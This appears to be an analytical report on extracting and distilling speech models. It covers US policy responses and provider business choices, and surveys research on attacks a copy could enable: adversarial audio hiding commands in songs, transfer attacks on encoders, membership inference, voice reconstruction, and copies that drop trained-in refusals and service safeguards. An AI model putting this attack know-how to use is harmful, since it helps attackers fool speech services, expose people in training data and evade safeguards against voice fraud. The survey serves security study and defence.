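In the April memo, the US government promised to share information with American AI companies, develop defences with them and explore ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. The Next Web notes that the memo came with no sanctions or Entity List additions. In July, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that a White House official had accused Moonshot of using Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. By mid-October, however, the government had still put no Chinese company on the Entity List for distillation, according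 to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

The government may not need new laws to act against model copying. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the government consider using the Entity List and a 2022 law on stolen intellectual property, and that the White House state which powers it intends to use.

Uncertainty about competition law also hinders American AI companies from sharing information about copiers. Just Security recommends that the antitrust authorities reassure them, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014. Harrigan's own bill, introduced in October with the Democrat George Whitesides, is milder than the other two. Johnson reports that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on stopping distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first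 have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models.

### What a provider can choose to sell

A provider could release the weights and earn money by running or adapting the model for customers. This is the best outcome for researchers, who can then examine every layer and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Small firms can run HuBERT Base on modest hardware, though a 7-billion-parameter encoder costs more to run. But a company that depends on selling access might not recover its training costs this way, which would leave researchers relying on companies like Meta that make their money elsewhere. Waiting a year or two to release each model would protect its most profitable period but leave researchers with older models.

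Selling only finished outputs, such as transcripts, would make the encoder harder to copy, though rivals could still train recognisers on the transcripts. It would also keep customers from building anything new on the encoder. A small firm that wanted to detect stress in callers' voices would need to use a free encoder or train its own, and researchers could not study what the closed encoder had learned.

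A provider that vets its customers can keep selling representations, but it has to pay for the checks, which burden students and small firms most. Sanctions would add to this work. According to Just Security, American cloud companies and sellers of model access would face substantial screening duties if Chinese laboratories were put on the Entity List.

Trade-secret law may give providers a reason to adopt these restrictions. Chambers notes that stronger defences against extraction prompts could improve an owner's claim that the hidden instructions are secret. If courts apply the same reasoning to encoders, a provider that sells detailed vectors to anyone would have a weaker case than one that sells them only to a few approved customers.

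A provider could limit the harm to researchers by allowing them, in its terms, to train models on its outputs. Both bills exclude training that the owner permits, so a foreign university could then study distillation without risking sanctions. The provider would still have to check applicants, because copiers would pose as researchers, as Anthropic has already found with its accounts for security research.

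## Attacks that a copied speech model could make easier

Copying can also harm people who never buy the provider's service. An attacker can use a private copy, without sending the provider any more queries, to look for sounds that would fool the original model or for information about the people whose recordings trained it. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) lists both dangers for language models.

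Only two of the experiments below, one on text and one on speech, used a copy trained on the target's answers. The others used open models or the live service, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks that use a copy.

### Attacks made with a real copy

He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, copied four text classifiers, the cheapest for an estimated $7 in queries. They used each copy to find misspellings that would mislead it, then sent the misspelt texts to the original, which misclassified 36 to 65 per cent of them. Using five times as many queries to make the copies increased the error rate for three of the four classifiers, in one case from 65 to 77 per cent.

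A copy's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful it is for crafting inputs that fool the original. He et al. tested a larger and a smaller version of BERT as original and copy, in all four combinations, on news classification. Every copy was 90 or 91 per cent accurate, but the share of misspelt texts that fooled the original ranged from 37 to 59 per cent, and was lower when the two models differed in size. They compared their attack with cruder ways of choosing the misspellings, but not with using a public classifier that had never learned from the original, so the figures don't measure how much the copying contributed.

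*Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) compared attacks on commercial speech recognisers with and without a copied model. The attacks used adversarial audio, which is sound altered so that a system misrecognises it. In this case, spoken commands were hidden in songs and played to the recognisers. One version of the attack used only an open recogniser. The other added a rough copy of each service, trained on its answers to about 1,500 queries (4.6 hours of synthetic speech).

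| Service, in 2019 | Commands that worked, open model only (of 10) | With a rough copy as well (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Google, phone-call model | 10 | 10 |
| Google, command model | 0 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 10 |
| IBM | 3 | 10 |
| Amazon | 1 | 4 |

Against Google's command model, attacks made with only a copy trained on nearly 24 hours of Google's answers succeeded for one command out of four. Attacks made with two open models, neither trained on Google's answers, also succeeded for one. Attacks that combined an open model with the copy succeeded for all four. The test was tiny, but it is the best evidence that extraction has helped anyone attack a speech service.

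### Public models that worked without a copy

Better attacks have since removed much of that advantage. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes ZQ-Attack, which uses four small public recognisers to make an audio clip and sends nothing to the target until the clip is finished. It succeeded with all ten commands on services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, and with all 20 commands in a second set.

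"Success" here means only that at least one clip worked for each command. OpenAI's service was running Whisper large-v2, which anyone can download, so only three of the four targets were closed. Fang and colleagues tested Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa by playing each clip up to three times from a loudspeaker close to the device in a quiet office. An average of 6.6 out of ten clips worked for each command.

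A copy could not raise ZQ-Attack's success rate against the four services, which was already 100 per cent, but it might make the clips harder to notice. Listeners with headphones could make out 23 per cent of the hidden commands after hearing the clips twice. In the test on the four services, the song had about 155 times as much power as the added sound, compared with about 18 times for an older attack that also succeeded with every command but needed 30,000 queries. When ZQ-Attack used one public recogniser instead of four, its average success rate fell to 81 per cent and the added sound became louder. A good copy might therefore replace some of the public models.

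Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, attacked speech recognisers by altering a recording's WavLM representation and turning the result back into sound. They used the public Whisper-small model to choose the changes. On the altered speech, the much larger Whisper-large had a word error rate of 53 per cent, and recognisers built on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 had rates of 40 and 42 per cent. Defences trained to resist added noise lowered the error rate on Whisper-small itself only from 75 per cent to between 67 and 71.

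This attack is meant only to cause mistakes, which is easier than making a recogniser output a chosen command, and its targets were open models. However, the attackers altered the speech with WavLM, which is public, and did not need a copy of the target's encoder.

### The exact encoder and a different one

An attacker might instead target the many products that customers build on one encoder. In *Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested this on SUPERB tasks without access to the small models on top of the encoder. They added faint noise to push the encoder's output away from its normal value. In one version they designed the noise using the target encoder, and in the other they used HuBERT to attack wav2vec 2.0, or the reverse.

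The table gives error rates in per cent. The speech recognition figures are word error rates, and the others are the percentage of clips that the system got wrong. All the error rates were zero without added noise.

| Target and task | Noise designed on the target | Noise designed on the other encoder | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, keyword spotting | 35.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| HuBERT, emotion recognition | 21.7 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
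| HuBERT, speech recognition | 26.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0, keyword spotting | 34.3 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0, emotion recognition | 20.7 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0, speech recognition | 19.2 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Having the exact encoder made a large difference, especially against HuBERT. Five listeners could tell the altered clips from the originals only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But Wu and colleagues used the real weights, so an attack designed on a copy would probably give results between those in the first two columns.

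Later transfer attacks were stronger. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) used public versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT to design noise meant to make other recognisers output a chosen sentence. Six recognisers whose encoders had learned from similar audiobooks output 50 to 81 per cent of the chosen words. The figure was about 20 per cent for two recognisers whose encoders had learned partly or wholly from other audio, and 6 to 8 per cent for four that had no self-supervised pretraining.

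A closed encoder trained on a company's own recordings resembles the 20 per cent cases, so a copy could help most here. Even in those cases, the public models caused enough errors to stop the recognisers from transcribing the real words at all.

*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) offers a possible reason why such attacks transfer. Noise along one direction shared by several speech models gave HuBERT a word error rate of 155 per cent on 30 clips. (The rate can pass 100 because invented words count as errors.) The full attack reached 192 per cent, and the part of it outside the shared direction reached 26. An attacker may therefore already be able to learn most of a closed encoder's weakness from a public model, although these figures would overstate the transfer if HuBERT was one of the models used to find the direction.

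Choosing the right public model to stand in for the target is hard because studies favour different ones. Olivier and colleagues found that HuBERT Large was the best stand-in for other encoders. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) found that wav2vec 2.0 worked better than HuBERT. Attacks built on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's average word error rate from about 2 to 11.3 per cent, while attacks built on HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's to 8.4 per cent. A copy of the target would spare the attacker some of this guesswork.

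### What a faithful copy would add

Adversarial noise exploits how an encoder reacts to small changes in its input. For a small disturbance δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x) δ,

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the encoder's outputs with respect to the audio. Extraction trains the surrogate to match f(x), and a surrogate can do that well while getting J(x) wrong. In one dimension, suppose f̂(x) = f(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x). The two outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes can differ by 10. High fidelity on ordinary recordings therefore doesn't guarantee that the copy shares the original's weak spots.

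A two-layer surrogate like Hsu, Li and colleagues' is also handicapped by being smaller than the model it copies. A mismatch in size weakened He and colleagues' attacks on text classifiers, and it would be greater here.

Olivier and colleagues' results give some idea of how having the right encoder helps an attacker. They designed attacks on recognisers built from wav2vec 2.0 Base with different amounts of transcribed speech, then tried them on other recognisers. The figures below show the percentage of characters that matched the attacker's chosen sentence. A figure under about 20 is no better than the match between two unrelated sentences.

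| Transcribed speech used for the attacker's recogniser | Targets built on the same encoder | Targets built on other encoders |
|---|---|---|
| 960 hours | 43 and 69 | 45 and 29 |
| 10 hours | 64 and 81 | 13 and 6 |
| 1 hour | 53 and 73 | 8 and 3 |

Having the same encoder helps an attacker a great deal when they have little transcribed speech, but much less when they have plenty. HuBERT Large scored between 56 and 84 when used against other encoders. These results again come from the exact pretrained weights, so they are closer to an upper limit for a copy.

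Access to the encoder alone can also be enough to attack a much larger system. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, steered the open model Qwen2-Audio towards chosen answers without using its language model. A faithful copy of a closed encoder might allow the same attack, but they used the original encoder.

To test whether copying makes attacks easier, researchers could attack one encoder using its own weights, a copy made with ten hours of queries, the model the copy started from, and the best public encoder. The difference between the results for the copy and the public encoder would show what copying adds for an attacker who can already download HuBERT.

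### Who was in the training data

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a recording or a person was in a model's training data. This could reveal private information. For example, if a company trained an encoder on calls to a clinic, learning that someone's voice was in the training data would suggest that they had used the clinic.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Self-supervised Speech Models* (Tseng, Kao and Lee, 2022) reported attacks that distinguish HuBERT's training data from other data with an AUC of 0.94 for single recordings and 0.9999 for speakers. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training example scores higher than a randomly chosen example from outside the training set, so guessing gives 0.5.

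The attacks needed only the encoder's outputs, the same access that extraction requires, so an attacker would not have needed to copy the model first. The test for single recordings used a vector for every frame, but the test for speakers averaged each recording into one vector, so it might still work against a service that returned only one vector per clip.

The scores probably overstate the danger. Tseng and colleagues compared LibriSpeech's training recordings with its development and test recordings. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) found that simple acoustic measurements separate LibriSpeech's training and test recordings with an AUC of 0.998, with no model involved. The test for HuBERT's memorization may therefore be partly detecting these acoustic differences.

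One of Tseng and colleagues' own results supports this. When they played every clip backwards, the AUC for single recordings on HuBERT fell only from 0.936 to 0.932. HuBERT had never trained on backward speech, so nearly all of that score probably comes from something other than memory of particular recordings. They instead took the result as a sign that simple changes to the training audio would not protect an encoder.

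Fairer comparisons on audio language models, which answer questions about sound, give much lower scores. On two datasets whose training and test recordings were hard to tell apart, Dong and colleagues got AUCs between 0.49 and 0.52. *AudioTrace* (2026) assigned recordings to the training set at random and found that older attacks adapted to audio scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on three models. Encoders may behave differently, so the HuBERT test is worth repeating with a random split.

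A copy would probably preserve even less of the signal, because the copier trains it on the target's outputs for other recordings, which gives it little chance to learn how the target responds to its own training data. In *Reducing audio membership inference attack accuracy to chance*, Lomnitz, Lopatina and colleagues (2019) initially identified a speaker classifier's training data with 86 per cent precision. Defences including a form of distillation reduced the attack to chance.

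The copier's own training data would also make membership tests on the copy harder to interpret. Hsu, Li and colleagues' surrogate and HuBERT had both been trained on LibriSpeech before the first query. If a membership test on that surrogate detected a LibriSpeech recording, the result might only reflect the surrogate's own pretraining.

### Rebuilding voices

Someone with full access to a speaker recogniser can try to rebuild the voices it learned. Pizzi, Boenisch and colleagues (2023) produced clips this way in *Introducing Model Inversion Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition*, and the recogniser assigned them to the right person up to 90 per cent of the time. The clips did not sound much like the speaker and sometimes did not sound like speech. Cloned speech made from them did not fully fool the researchers who listened to it.

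This attack needs the model's internals, so a copy could in principle make it possible against a closed service. Afonja and colleagues' copy of a speaker classifier would be a natural one to test because it learned the target's list of people. For the attack to work, a clip that fools the copy would also have to fool the original, which Pizzi and colleagues had no reason to test. A copied general-purpose encoder is less useful because it has no list of people to reconstruct.

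Voice login systems store a vector for each enrolled customer and compare it with the vector of anyone claiming to be that customer. An attacker who copies the encoder doesn't get the stored vectors. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) got past such systems without a recording of the victim, and succeeded up to 91.65 per cent of the time with 50 queries. Their attack relied on similarity scores from the live system, so hiding those scores would do more to stop it than preventing extraction would.

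A copied encoder might help an attacker who has also stolen stored vectors to reconstruct the original inputs. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, reconstructed short texts from vectors made by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related instructions exactly, ignoring capital letters, and 24.5 per cent of general ones. Learning to do this takes many examples of inputs and their vectors, which someone who copied a paid service has already bought. The copy could also produce more examples for free. It is unknown whether this would work on recordings, since speech vectors contain the voice and background as well as the words.

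### Abilities without the provider's restrictions

A copy may also have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Some safeguards belong to the service, such as identity checks, usage logs and filters on requests. A copier can't learn these from the model's outputs and has no reason to rebuild them. The developer trains other safeguards into the model, such as refusing certain requests, but a copier can leave the refusals out of the copy's training data.

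The argument is strongest for language models. According to Anthropic, copying them can pass on abilities in subjects such as biology and hacking. The argument applies only weakly to speech encoders, which have no requests to refuse, so most restrictions on their use are in the contract. For example, the provider may forbid customers to identify strangers with the encoder and close the accounts of those who do, but it cannot cut off someone who runs their own copy.

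That loss of control is real but small, because anyone who wants to track voices across recordings can already download HuBERT Large. A copy would matter more if the closed encoder were much better at, for example, recognising people over bad phone lines, and the copy kept that advantage.

Model extraction poses a greater risk for a voice-cloning service. The service can ask for proof that a speaker has agreed, refuse to clone the voices of well-known people, mark its output and keep records that help police trace a fraud. Someone with an unrestricted copy could avoid these safeguards and imitate a victim's relative on the phone.

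Extraction doesn't easily give a copier the ability to imitate any voice, though. A model trained on speech bought in a provider's stock voices learns those voices, not how to imitate new ones. To copy that broader ability, the copier would want examples made from many reference voices. If the provider checks consent for each voice to prevent misuse, the checks also slow down the copying. A watermark in the purchased speech may also carry over into the copy, as it did in tests of LambdaMark, and would help identify fake recordings later.

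Voice-cloning models such as XTTS and CosyVoice 2 are also public, and a fraudster can run them without going through a provider. Copying a closed service would therefore add danger only to the extent that the service imitates voices more convincingly than the public models do and the copy keeps that quality. The experiments on copied speech models haven't measured either of these.
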